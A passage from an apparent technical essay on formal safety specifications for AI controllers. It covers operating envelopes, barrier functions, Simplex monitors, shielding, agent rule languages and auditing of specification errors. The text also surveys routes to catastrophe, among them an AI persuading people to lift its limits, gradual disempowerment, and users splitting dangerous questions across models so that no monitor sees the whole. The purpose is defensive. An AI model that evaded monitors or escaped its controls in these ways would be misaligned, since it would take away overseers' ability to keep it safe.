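Expiry works only if the operator can safely let the certificate lapse. The grid's engineers must be ready to take over each midnight, which means keeping enough staff and practising the handover. If they can no longer do so after a few years of relying on the controller, refusing a renewal could cause a blackout, and whoever runs the verifier will be under heavy pressure to approve.

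## Keeping within operating limits

People who depend on a system would usually rather keep it running in safe conditions than stop it. An operating envelope is the region of measured conditions within which a system may run. Engineers have enforced such envelopes on chemical plants, reactors and aircraft for decades, so they have far more practical experience with this kind of safety property than with the others.

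### Interlocks, trips and envelope protection

An interlock prevents a control action that could start an accident. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open. A trip detects that a reading has passed a set point and brings the plant to a safe state, for example by closing a feed valve when the pressure in a reactor gets too high. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance for sites with major hazards, describes interlocks as releasing automatically once the danger is gone, but says trips generally shouldn't.

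The set point has to be stricter than the limit it protects. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's definition, in *Limiting safety system settings* (2007), requires the automatic action to correct the problem before the plant exceeds the safety limit. Suppose a vessel must stay below 10 bar, its pressure can rise by 0.2 bar per second, and the valve takes five seconds to close. The trip must then act at 9 bar, or at a reading of 8.7 bar if the gauge can read 0.3 bar too low.

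HSE also wants trips to be independent of the ordinary control system, since the failure of a shared sensor or power supply could disable both. An operator watching a dial is a poor substitute for a trip, as HSE typically assumes that an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in a hundred.

Envelope protection works continuously by limiting what a pilot's commands can do. In normal mode, the Airbus A350-900's flight computers keep the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15, and keep the aircraft from rolling more than 67 degrees to either side, according to the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for that model. Airbus (2023) lists further protections against excessive speed, excessive structural load, and stalling, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

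Many of the FAA's requirements here restrict the protection instead of the pilot. With the flaps retracted, the A350's computers must let the pilot pull at least 2.5 g at normal speeds. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2023) for the A321neo XLR add that protections must not block manoeuvres needed in an emergency, work against each other, or hinder recovery if the aircraft exceeds its limits. An AI specification with operating limits needs similar clauses, because a limit that is too tight can also cause an accident.

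People have long disputed whether pilots should be able to override a limit. On the A380 they cannot override the load limit, although the FAA's *Special Conditions* (2006) acknowledge that some pilots had come to value the extra manoeuvrability for avoiding collisions. Airbus answered with research showing that pilots rarely, if ever, used it for that purpose. Airbus also reports 89% fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. These aircraft are newer in many other ways, so the protections probably account for only part of the difference.

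### The frequency band of the British grid

British law sets the grid's frequency at 50 hertz and allows it to vary by 1%, which gives the band of 49.5 to 50.5 hertz used in earlier examples. The system operator normally aims for 49.8 to 50.2. If the frequency falls below 49.5, the operator has to bring it back within a minute. At 48.8 hertz, relays trip automatically and start to disconnect some customers to protect everyone else's supply. This happened on 9 August 2019, when more than a million customers lost power.

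A reading of exactly 50 hertz doesn't show that the grid can stay in the band. If a power station fails and nothing responds, the frequency initially falls at a rate of

$$\frac{50\,\Delta P}{2E}\ \text{hertz per second},$$

where $\Delta P$ is the lost power in gigawatts and $E$ is the grid's inertia, the energy stored in its spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds. With an inertia of 120, losing 1.8 gigawatts would take the frequency from 50 to 49.2 hertz in about 2.1 seconds. With an inertia of 102, it would take 1.8 seconds. Batteries that respond in two seconds would be quick enough in the first case and too slow in the second, although the frequency beforehand was the same.

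These figures are the old and new minimums for Britain. Ofgem, the energy regulator, approved the change in its *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), together with 200 megawatts of extra fast reserve. It had refused approval in December 2025 and required clearer evidence for the simulations and probabilities. The operator will lower the minimum in two stages, with at least ten weeks of trials.

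The frequency can still leave this band, because the operator doesn't protect the grid against every combination of simultaneous failures. Doing so would double its spending on fast reserve. At the old minimum, the operator estimated that the frequency would fall below 49.2 hertz once in 7.3 years. Ofgem says in one account that the package leaves this risk unchanged, and in another that it reduces the risk to once in 23 years.

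### Invariant regions

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry, and it can brake at 5 metres per second squared. If the specification says only that the car must not touch the lorry, a car 30 metres away satisfies it. But the car needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 40 \text{ metres}$$

to stop, so it will crash whatever it does. A gap of 40 metres is the edge.

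A specification writer therefore needs a smaller region that the system is able to stay in. A region $I$ is invariant, in the sense that matters for a controller, if

$$\forall s \in I\ \ \exists a\ \ \forall s' \in \text{Next}(s,a):\quad s' \in I,$$

where $\text{Next}(s,a)$ is the set of states that the world model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. In words, every state in the region offers at least one action that keeps the system in the region, whatever the environment does. For the car, $I$ contains every combination of gap $d$ and speed $v$ with $d \ge v^2/2b$, and at the edge the action is full braking.

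If there are finitely many states, a verifier can find the largest invariant region by elimination. It starts with all the safe states and deletes each one where no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Each deletion can leave other states without such an action, so the verifier repeats this until there are no more states to delete. The obstacle is the number of states, since ten variables with 100 possible values each give $10^{20}$.

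For continuous variables, the standard methods divide the space of states into a fine grid and become impractical beyond about six variables. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead trains neural networks to approximate the region of states from which the system can be kept safe, and does so for a simulated quadcopter with 13 variables and an artificial system with 40. The approximation may include states from which the system can't be kept safe, so a verifier still has to check it.

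### Control barrier functions

A monitor that intervened only at the edge would let the car approach at full speed and then brake as hard as possible. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections. It is a function $h$ of the state that is at least 0 inside the region and negative outside, and for which some available action always satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. (More general versions replace $\alpha h$ with another increasing function of $h$.) The condition lets $h$ fall quickly while it is large, but once $h$ reaches 0 it can't fall any further. A system that starts in the region and always obeys the condition therefore never leaves.

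For the car, $h = d - v^2/2b$ works. If $u$ is the car's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes, then $dh/dt = -v - vu/b$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ per second and a speed of 20 metres per second, this gives the following limits.

| Gap to the lorry | $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 | 2.5 m/s² |
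| 80 m | 40 | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter compares the AI's proposed acceleration with this limit and reduces it only if it is too high. The filter needs no information about how the AI chose that acceleration. Aaron Ames and colleagues, who developed the modern form of the method in the 2010s, used adaptive cruise control as an example.

But it does need a figure for how hard the car can brake. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at 40 metres hits the lorry at about 9 metres per second. The designer should therefore assume the weakest braking the road might allow. The delay between checks also requires a margin. If the filter runs ten times a second and the car might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks, the edge moves from 40 metres to about 43.

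### Backup controllers

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, applies the same reasoning to a controller that nobody can verify. A simple backup controller stands by, and engineers prove that it can keep the system inside some region $I_b$. A monitor lets the untrusted controller take action $a$ in state $s$ only if

$$\text{Next}(s,a) \subseteq I_b,$$

and otherwise hands control to the backup. If the system starts in $I_b$, it stays there, since every approved action leads back into the region and the backup never leaves it. Engineers have to verify the backup, the monitor and the switch between them, but not the AI. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the Boeing 777 as an example, with a sophisticated main flight controller and a secondary one based on the older 747's.

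For the grid controller, the backup could be a fixed rule that discharges the batteries when the frequency falls and charges them when it rises. This rule can't help if the batteries are empty, so the monitor must switch to it while they still hold enough energy. A cruder backup works in a smaller region, so it interrupts the AI more often.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA includes a design that engineers generally call run-time assurance. If verification of the high-performance policy fails, the system switches to a backup policy that performs worse but has stronger guarantees in more situations. The thesis also suggests a verifier fast enough to run during operation. It would check only the current situation, which could be feasible even when checking every case in advance is not.

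The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which supervises human pilots, has the most impressive operational record. The US Air Force began installing it in 2014. Flying a working aircraft into the ground had caused about a quarter of the Air Force's F-16 losses and three quarters of its F-16 pilot deaths. The software continually predicts the path of an automatic recovery, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over only when the recovery is about to become impossible, because its designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions.

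In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived at more than 650 knots until its automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it out at about 4,400 feet. Lockheed Martin, which makes the aircraft, has credited the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The system depends on a measured position, well-understood flight dynamics and a recovery manoeuvre that nearly always works.

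### Shielding a system that learns

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error, but some errors are unacceptable even once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues compute an invariant region from a temporal-logic specification and a simplified model of the environment, then use it to build a shield that restricts the agent. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions before each choice or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it.

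One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and people draw up to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. If the agent closes the valve with only 3 litres left, the tank could be empty before the valve may open again. The shield therefore stops the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres. It also stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, since three seconds could add 6 litres. Between those levels, the agent is free to look for the most energy-efficient schedule.

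In tests that also included a simulated car and the game Pac-Man, the shields prevented violations both during and after training. The agents often learned faster because they spent no time on disastrous actions. Dalrymple suggests shielding for the same reason.

A shield that forbids all risk may leave the agent with no permitted actions. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows a limited probability of failure and adds a state variable that tracks how much of this risk the agent may still take. Earlier methods with strict guarantees mostly relied on linear programs, which restricted them to small problems. The new method scales to larger problems and its guarantee also covers training, but its users must already know the part of the environment's dynamics that affects safety.

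### When the protection fails or causes the accident

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, could treat patients with a weak electron beam or with X-rays. It made the X-rays by firing an electron beam about a hundred times stronger at a metal target. The strong beam was dangerous if the target was not in the way. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware interlocks to prevent this, but the manufacturer left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died.

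Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner traced one of the faults to a one-byte variable. The software checked the machine's position whenever the variable wasn't zero, but it set the variable by adding 1 on each pass, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The Therac-20 shared a different fault with the Therac-25, but its interlocks stopped the beam, so the fault only blew fuses.

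On the Boeing 737 MAX, the protection itself caused two crashes that killed 346 people. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when the angle between the wings and the airflow became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave falsely high readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too large.

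In 2006, the FAA required that the failure of a protection on the A380 not create hazardous flight conditions. It also allowed the systems that compensate for the aircraft's reduced speed margin to fail as often as once in 1,000 flight hours, partly because the crew would get a warning and have a procedure to follow. By contrast, Boeing left MCAS out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.

More sensors alone don't solve the problem. Airbus says its protections remain available after any single system failure, but they can still do the wrong thing. In 2008 one of three data units on a Qantas A330 sent false spikes, and the flight computers twice pitched the aircraft down, injuring more than 100 people. Several sensors can also fail together. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330, which then lost its stall protection. The crew stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board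 died.

A specification should therefore limit both missed and false interventions. Suppose the grid's AI would leave its safe region once a year, and the monitor misses 1 in 100 such cases. Suppose the monitor also raises ten false alarms a year, and each sudden handover has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a blackout. Missed cases then cause at most 0.01 blackouts a year, while false alarms cause 0.02. Making the monitor more sensitive could therefore make the grid less safe, if it raises more false alarms.

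### Staying where the world model is valid

Every region in these examples comes from a model that is accurate only in some conditions. A system's operational design domain, a term from the driving standard J3016, is the set of conditions it was designed for. A self-driving taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city at up to 50 kilometres per hour, without snow. The car must stop safely before it leaves the domain, so it has to predict snow or notice it early.

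In their 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest giving a self-driving car's backup system its own world model, with weaker assumptions. This model might make no assumptions about other drivers beyond the physical limits of their cars. They also suggest that a specification could require an AI system never to move the world outside the domain where the scientific theories behind the proof are known to be accurate.

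A verifier can use a model to prove, without circularity, that the system stays where the model is accurate. Let $D$ be the set of states where the model correctly lists what can happen next. Suppose the real system starts in $D$, and the verifier proves that no step from a state in $D$ leads outside it. Then the first real step ends in $D$, so the model is still accurate for the second step, and so on. The argument fails if the modellers have included states in $D$ where the model is inaccurate, or if something they left out of the model, such as an earthquake, pushes the system out of $D$.

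A monitor can partly guard against this by checking whether incoming data fit the model, as Dalrymple's thesis proposes. For instance, it could compare each second's frequency with the model's prediction and switch to the backup if the error is too large. If an accurate model would produce an error that large once in a million seconds, the monitor will raise a false alarm about every 12 days. It will still miss faults that leave the readings normal until it is too late, such as a relay that works in ordinary conditions but jams under overload.

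### Limits for software agents

Most of these methods need measured variables and known dynamics. An agent that writes text has no measured variable for how close it is to causing harm, and no equation that predicts how its next sentence will change that. It can also go from a harmless state to a disaster by sending a single message, so there may be no point in between at which a safety trip could stop it.

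The agent itself may also change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety arguments in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes. Developers discover many of an AI model's abilities only after training it. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, so the company's test results may apply to a version that is no longer running.

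However, a software agent affects other computers through tool calls, which software can inspect. Interlocks carry over best to such agents. An agent without credentials for a live database can't delete it, whatever it writes. Trips can limit damage that builds up, for example by suspending an agent that deletes more than 20 files in a minute. Backup controllers carry over badly, because nobody has a simple, verified program that can take over a half-finished negotiation. The usual fallback is to stop and ask a person. If people approving an agent's requests are no more reliable than HSE's typical operator, they will get one in ten of the important ones wrong.

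AgentSpec, which Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun presented in 2025, is a small language for writing such limits. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, when the agent is about to send a file, a rule could check whether the recipient is outside the company and, if so, ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, substitute another action, or make the model reconsider.

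In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that run code. It also eliminated all hazardous actions by simulated household robots and made simulated self-driving cars obey every traffic law tested. The checks took milliseconds. The results are worst for code, probably because a program can do the same damage in many ways, whereas a robot has relatively few actions.

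Writing the rules is still the difficult part. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them for the household robots, about 96% of the actions they flagged were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Its rules identified 87% of risky code and kept the cars within the law in five of eight scenarios. Newer models would presumably do better, but even if a rule set stops 90% of unsafe attempts, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has about an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Access limits don't have this weakness when they hold in every case, so specification writers should use them for the worst outcomes and pattern-matching rules for the rest.

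*ShieldAgent* (2025) tries to cover more cases by using a language model as the guard. It extracts rules from policy documents and checks the agent's actions against them. It caught about 90% of violations on average and outperformed earlier guards by about 11%. The guard is useful as an extra layer, but its assessment of a situation can be wrong and nobody has bounded these errors, so it can't serve as the verified monitor in a Simplex design.

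Like spending caps, these limits don't cover what people do after reading the agent's words.

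## Combining the properties into one specification

A full specification needs several kinds of property at once, because a system can satisfy one and violate another. A grid controller could keep the frequency perfectly steady while signing up every battery in the region, or it could control very few batteries and still overload a cable. The table gives an invented first draft of a specification for a 24-hour deployment, and several of its lines are wrong.

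| Kind | In words | In notation |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on harm | No street loses power that the region's engineers would have kept on | $\Box\,\neg(h \wedge \neg h_\varnothing)$ |
| Boundary | The controller never disconnects a customer who hasn't agreed to it | $\Box(\text{disconnect} \rightarrow \text{consent})$ |
| Reversibility | The engineers always have at least a 99% chance of restoring all power within 24 hours | $\Box(W_T \ge 0.99)$ |
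| Resources and power | The controller never controls more than a fifth of the region's battery capacity, including batteries under contract | $\Box(c \le 0.2)$ |
| Stopping | Within five seconds of a stop order, every battery is at rest and stays there | $\Box(\text{stop order} \rightarrow \Diamond_{\le 5}\,\Box\,\text{at rest})$ |
| Operating limits | The frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz | $\Box(49.5 \le f \le 50.5)$ |

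Here $h$ means that the street has lost power at some point so far, and $h_\varnothing$ means the same in a copy of the grid that the engineers run without the controller. $W_T$ is the engineers' guaranteed chance of recovery, and $c$ is the controller's share of battery capacity. If the lines are $\varphi_1$ to $\varphi_6$, the whole specification is

$$\sup_p\ \Pr\nolimits_p\big(\neg(\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_6)\big) \le 0.0001,$$

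so the daily allowance of 1 in 10,000 now covers a failure of any line.

### An emergency in which the lines conflict

Suppose a storm cuts the region off from its neighbours. The batteries supply the missing 200 megawatts, no other reserve can start for ten minutes, and the controller has already switched off everyone who agreed to wait. The operators then order a stop because they suspect a fault in the controller. If the region has 12 gigawatt-seconds of inertia, the frequency falls at

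$$\frac{50 \times 0.2}{2 \times 12} \approx 0.42\ \text{hertz per second}$$

once the batteries are at rest, and leaves the band 1.2 seconds later. Only disconnecting 200 megawatts of customers would prevent this. The controller must therefore stop late, disconnect customers or let the frequency leave the band. It can satisfy any two of these three lines, so a reviewer who compares the lines in pairs will miss the conflict.

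A verifier can search for such conflicts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 43 software projects for AI agents to verify. It accepts a formal proof that a group of specifications is contradictory, even if each can be satisfied alone. In one project, a specification required a text decoder to accept "=" as padding, and another required it to reject a range of characters that included "=". Human reviewers had missed the contradiction, but an AI agent found and proved it.

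A cap on the probability of failure can hide a conflict between properties. If emergencies like the storm happen one day in a million, a controller can fail in all of them and still meet the cap. When some failure is inevitable, the cap also gives no reason to prefer disconnecting a few streets to blacking out the region, because either counts as one failure.

### Rulebooks

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a way to rank imperfect outcomes, which they developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule $r$ gives an outcome a score of 0 if the outcome complies and a higher score the worse the violation. For example, a speed-limit rule could count the seconds above the limit. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority, in which some rules may be equal or unranked. Outcome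 $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if

$$\forall r:\ r(x) > r(y) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists r' > r:\ r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In words, wherever $x$ does worse on a rule, it does better on a more important one. No outcome is forbidden outright, because sometimes every available outcome is terrible and the car still has to choose.

In the storm, the controller has three main options.

| Option | Seconds late in stopping | Seconds outside the band | Megawatts of customers it disconnects |
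|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on time and disconnect nobody | 0 | 14,400 (a four-hour blackout) | 0 |
| Stop on time and disconnect customers | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Run the batteries until other reserve starts | 595 | 0 | 0 |

If stopping and frequency both rank above disconnection, disconnecting customers is the best option, so reviewers don't need to rank stopping against frequency. But if "never disconnect customers" came first and stopping second, a regional blackout would rank best, because the controller itself would have disconnected nobody.

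The disconnection should still count as a failure under the probability cap. If disconnections during emergencies did not count, a controller could gain by causing emergencies.

Strict priorities can also give disturbing results. In one of the nuTonomy experiments, a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the other lane, where it had more room to brake. But when avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding others, the planner kept the car in its lane, and it crashed at a higher speed.

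Uncertainty makes this worse. If the controller compared expected scores in strict order, a tiny reduction in the risk of a late stop could justify disconnecting a city. Rounding the scores before comparing them would prevent that. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends the formalism to uncertain outcomes, and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) applies it to control. Priorities may also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, gives the example of an on-duty ambulance, which may drive against traffic to make progress.

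Censi and colleagues prove that three kinds of edit never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking two unranked rules, merging equal rules into one score, and adding a rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore fix the top of the grid's rulebook and let operators add their own rules underneath. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and the team estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200. They thought nations should settle safety and liability priorities after public debate instead of leaving them to engineers.

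### A smaller specification for emergencies

In Dalrymple and colleagues' self-driving car example, the main specification is a rulebook, and the backup system has to maintain only a smaller core specification. For the grid, the core could have three rules: the AI's orders have no effect, the frequency stays within its band, and the backup disconnects no more customers than necessary to keep it there.

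The draft required every battery to be at rest after a stop order, but the operators only wanted the AI to stop. Rewording the requirement to say so removes most of the conflict in the storm. If the backup takes over the batteries within five seconds, it can keep them discharging until other reserve starts, and nobody has to lose power. A conflict between two requirements sometimes arises because one is badly worded, so reviewers should try rewording them before ranking them.

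The handover needs verification too. Ammann proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup as one composite system.

### Whether any useful controller can pass

The best evidence that a specification can be satisfied is a controller that satisfies it. The controller can be crude, but it should do something useful, such as cutting the region's energy costs by 1% in simulation. Otherwise, the specification might allow only controllers that do nothing.

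The draft fails this check. The British operator estimates that frequency falls below 49.2 hertz once in 7.3 years, or about a 1 in 2,700 chance per day, which is nearly four times the whole allowance. If the region has the same risk, no controller can pass. Counting a departure from the band only if the engineers would have avoided it fixes this. The reversibility line needs the same change, to allow for lightning.

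A specification that no controller can satisfy fails safely, since no controller gets approved, but a contradictory world model is much more dangerous. Suppose the modellers assume that a battery always delivers exactly what the controller orders, and that it never delivers more than 50 megawatts. An order for 60 megawatts then has no possible result in the model. The verifier takes the worst case over an empty set, which gives a blackout probability of 0, so any order above 50 megawatts looks perfectly safe. Reviewers should therefore check that the model allows at least one next state after every action.

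### Conditions that never arise

The stopping line holds trivially if the world model contains no stop orders. Engineers call this a vacuous pass. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking chip designs, gives the example of a rule about what happens when a counter exceeds 1. If the counter is stuck at 0 or 1, the chip satisfies the rule only because the counter never exceeds 1.

To detect this, a tool can replace the required response with something impossible:

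$$\Box(\text{stop order} \rightarrow \text{false}).$$

If the model still satisfies the formula, no stop order ever arises, so the original pass is meaningless. *Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic detection of such passes to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues and notes that it is now standard in commercial verification tools. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) adds a simple screen that rejects a pass if the specification reaches only one state or the checked property is always true.

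Probability caps create a subtler version of the problem. If the chance of a stop order in the model is one in a million per day, a controller that ignores every stop order violates the stopping requirement on only one day in a million, which is well within the cap. The specification should instead require that *after* any stop order, the chance of stopping in time is at least, say, 99.99%.

### Faulty controllers that should fail

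Reviewers can test a specification by breaking a controller on purpose and checking that it no longer passes. For example, the specification should reject a controller that ignores stop orders, one that uses 49.0 hertz as its lower limit, and one that takes over every battery by contract. But a controller that slowly ruins transformers would pass all six lines because nothing breaks within the day, so the specification needs a seventh line that caps transformer wear.

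In mutation testing, software generates the faults automatically. Amaral and Mendes (2025), in *MutDafny*, make 40 kinds of small change to programs in Dafny, a language with built-in verification. If a changed program still passes verification, its specification may be too weak. They applied the tool to 794 real programs, inspected by hand some of the changes that passed, and found five weak specifications, about one per 241 lines of code.

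Some altered programs that a specification fails to reject are harmless, since a change such as charging battery 4 before battery 3 may make no difference to safety. *SWE-Proof* (2026) therefore requires specifications to reject at least 80% of the altered programs instead of all of them, and requires individual review of the rest. It treats deliberately designed wrong programs as a stricter test than random changes.

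Reviewers can also alter the specification to check the tests. If removing the five-second deadline doesn't change the verdict on any test controller, the tests don't cover the deadline. The reviewers should then add a test controller that stops after a minute.

### Dividing the risk

It is often easier to bound the risk of each line separately than to bound the risk of any failure. If $F_i$ is the event that line $i$ fails, then

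$$\Pr(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_7) \le \sum_{i=1}^{7} \Pr(F_i),$$

whether or not the failures are independent. An allowance of 1 in 10,000 is 100 in a million. Reviewers could give 55 of these to the cap on harm, 15 each to reversibility and operating limits, and 5 each to the boundary, stopping and transformer wear. The limit on battery capacity needs none, because a monitor can refuse any contract that would exceed it.

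If the failures were independent, adding these probabilities would overstate the total risk by only about 0.003%. The overstatement is much larger when failures tend to happen together. Suppose a controller drives the frequency out of its band on 50 days in a million, and a blackout follows on 40 of them. Adding the two gives 90, although failures occur on only 50 days. This controller is well within the total allowance, but it exceeds the operating limits' allowance of 15 days in a million.

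Adding worst cases can also overstate the total risk. The frequency may be most likely to fall too low when a factory's furnace is on, and to rise too high when it's off. Adding the two worst cases counts both, although the furnace can't be on and off at the same time.

A verifier can avoid this waste by bounding the chance of any failure directly, for example with one supermartingale certificate that covers every forbidden state. This bound is harder to compute. It also doesn't distinguish a minor breach from a blackout, so the specification should keep a separate limit on the chance of a blackout.

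### How often specifications are wrong

Specification errors are common even for short programs. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. AI agents wrote their own specification for each problem and tried to prove it equivalent to the original. The audit found 80 of the originals arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding.

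In 48 of the 80 cases, the main fault was in how the author translated the idea into Lean. The most common mistake was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". In the grid's specification, this mistake would make the line about stopping require that somebody order a stop at every moment.

Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. On most of the rest, the agents proved a program correct against the wrong specification. Comparing two independently written specifications caught far more of the errors.

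Models have the same problem. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, had language models write specifications and programs for 3,037 programming puzzles, with automatic tests and AI judges to check them. Experts reviewed 300 of the puzzles and found errors in 21. Proving the programs correct revealed an error in one more, bringing the total to 22, or 7.3%. If each of the grid's seven lines independently had a 7.3% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be 41%.

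In *Vero*, formal checks found 38 defects among 2,705 specifications, even though people had reviewed every one. The true defect rate could be higher than 1.4%, because these checks catch contradictions and conflicts with the reference program but not a consistent specification that means the wrong thing. One AI auditor found 33 of the defects and another found 30, but the second found only five that the first had missed.

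A specification can also be unreliable if its writer works from faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models a requirement together with a program that violated it. Each model's specifications matched the requirement in only about a quarter of cases. A specification based on the grid controller's code could allow the code's mistakes, so its writer should start from the requirements.

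Agreement between models is useful but not conclusive. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), pairs of AI agents formalized the eligibility rules of clinical trials. One pair agreed on 44 specifications, one of which was impossible to satisfy.

Errors that make a specification too weak matter most, because they let unsafe systems pass. They were also the most common kind in *Re:Form* (2025), accounting for 60 of 115 failed specifications written by a model. A stricter review can reduce these errors if its users accept more rejections. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), the method whose accepted specifications were most often correct also rejected more tasks than the alternatives. That is a good trade for a power grid, because engineers can keep running the grid while someone revises a rejected specification.

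The rewritten line may be wrong too. In *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), an expert checked 30 edits meant to repair a specification and found that five introduced false claims. Reviewers should repeat all the checks after every repair.

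## Checking the specification against known routes to catastrophe

A specification can be consistent, satisfiable and correctly translated and still omit a danger nobody thought of. The grid's draft gained its cap on transformer wear only because somebody imagined a controller that slowly ruins transformers. A more systematic way to find omissions is to take a list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe and check which line of the specification would rule out each one.

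*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped to produce, is a good starting point. It covers AI help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI systems that escape human control, and accidents among interacting agents. But it has no chapter on concentration of power, where a small group uses AI to take control of a country or an economy. It also has no chapter on gradual disempowerment, though a footnote mentions a similar idea, "passive" loss of control.

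Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Ammann, described this last route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI took over these roles, institutions could stop serving people without any AI seizing power or breaking a rule.

| Route | Property most likely to block it | What this assumes | What still gets through |
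|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a pathogen | Operating limit: DNA synthesisers make only approved sequences | Every supplier follows the rule and nobody can tamper with the machines | The advice itself, and weapons that need no synthetic DNA |
| Attacks on infrastructure | Boundary: the system never enters a computer without permission | The definition of "enter" includes every channel | Attacks by AI systems that have no such limit |
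| A system escaping human control | Permission to run that expires, with caps on resources | Helpers inherit the limits, and all powerful hardware enforces them | A system that persuades people to lift the limits |
| Mass persuasion | Boundary: the system sends the public no messages | People will accept an AI that can't talk to them | Nearly everything, if the system is a chatbot |
| Concentration of power | Cap on what the owner comes to control, compared with doing nothing | Somebody other than the owner sets the cap | Power gained through many separate systems |
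| Gradual disempowerment | Reversibility: people can take back any task within a stated time | A model of politics and the economy over decades | Most of it, since each step looks reversible by itself |
| Accidents among many systems | Shared limit on simultaneous changes | A register of all the systems and a joint model | Systems that nobody registered |

A single property could cover every row of the table by capping the probability that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. But a verifier could check this only with a world model that included every route to catastrophe, so any route the writers forgot would be missing from the model instead of the specification. The properties in the table are much easier to check, but each covers only part of the danger.

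### A short text that helps someone make a weapon

Suppose a user asks the software agent why a step in a virology experiment keeps failing, and the agent replies with 300 words of correct advice. The reply costs less than a penny, takes ten seconds and leaves no process running. It crosses no boundary, because the user asked for it and chose to read it. A user can't be made to forget any reply, so a reversibility rule strict enough to block this one would block them all.

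AI systems can already give expert advice of this kind. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. Evidence is mixed on how much such advice helps a novice build a weapon, but several companies added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help.

A cap on harm does apply here, but the probability depends on who is asking. If the modellers treat the user's intentions as Knightian uncertainty, the worst case is a terrorist, and the agent can't answer any question whose answer would help one. If they use probabilities instead, they have to justify them. Say the agent answers 10 million such questions a year, one in a million comes from somebody planning an attack, and an answer raises that person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. The expected number of extra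 attacks per year is then

$$10^7 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} = 0.01.$$

If either guess is too low by a factor of 100, the result is one attack per year, and nobody has the data to rule out an error of that size. People can also split a dangerous question into harmless parts and ask different companies' models, so no single monitor has the whole conversation.

A limit is more practical at the point where somebody has to turn the text into a physical object. A DNA synthesiser could block any sequence that lacks a digital signature from a biosafety authority. The rule should list allowed sequences, because a list of known pathogens wouldn't include new designs. Researchers have already used AI to generate a substantially modified virus, although that virus infects bacteria.

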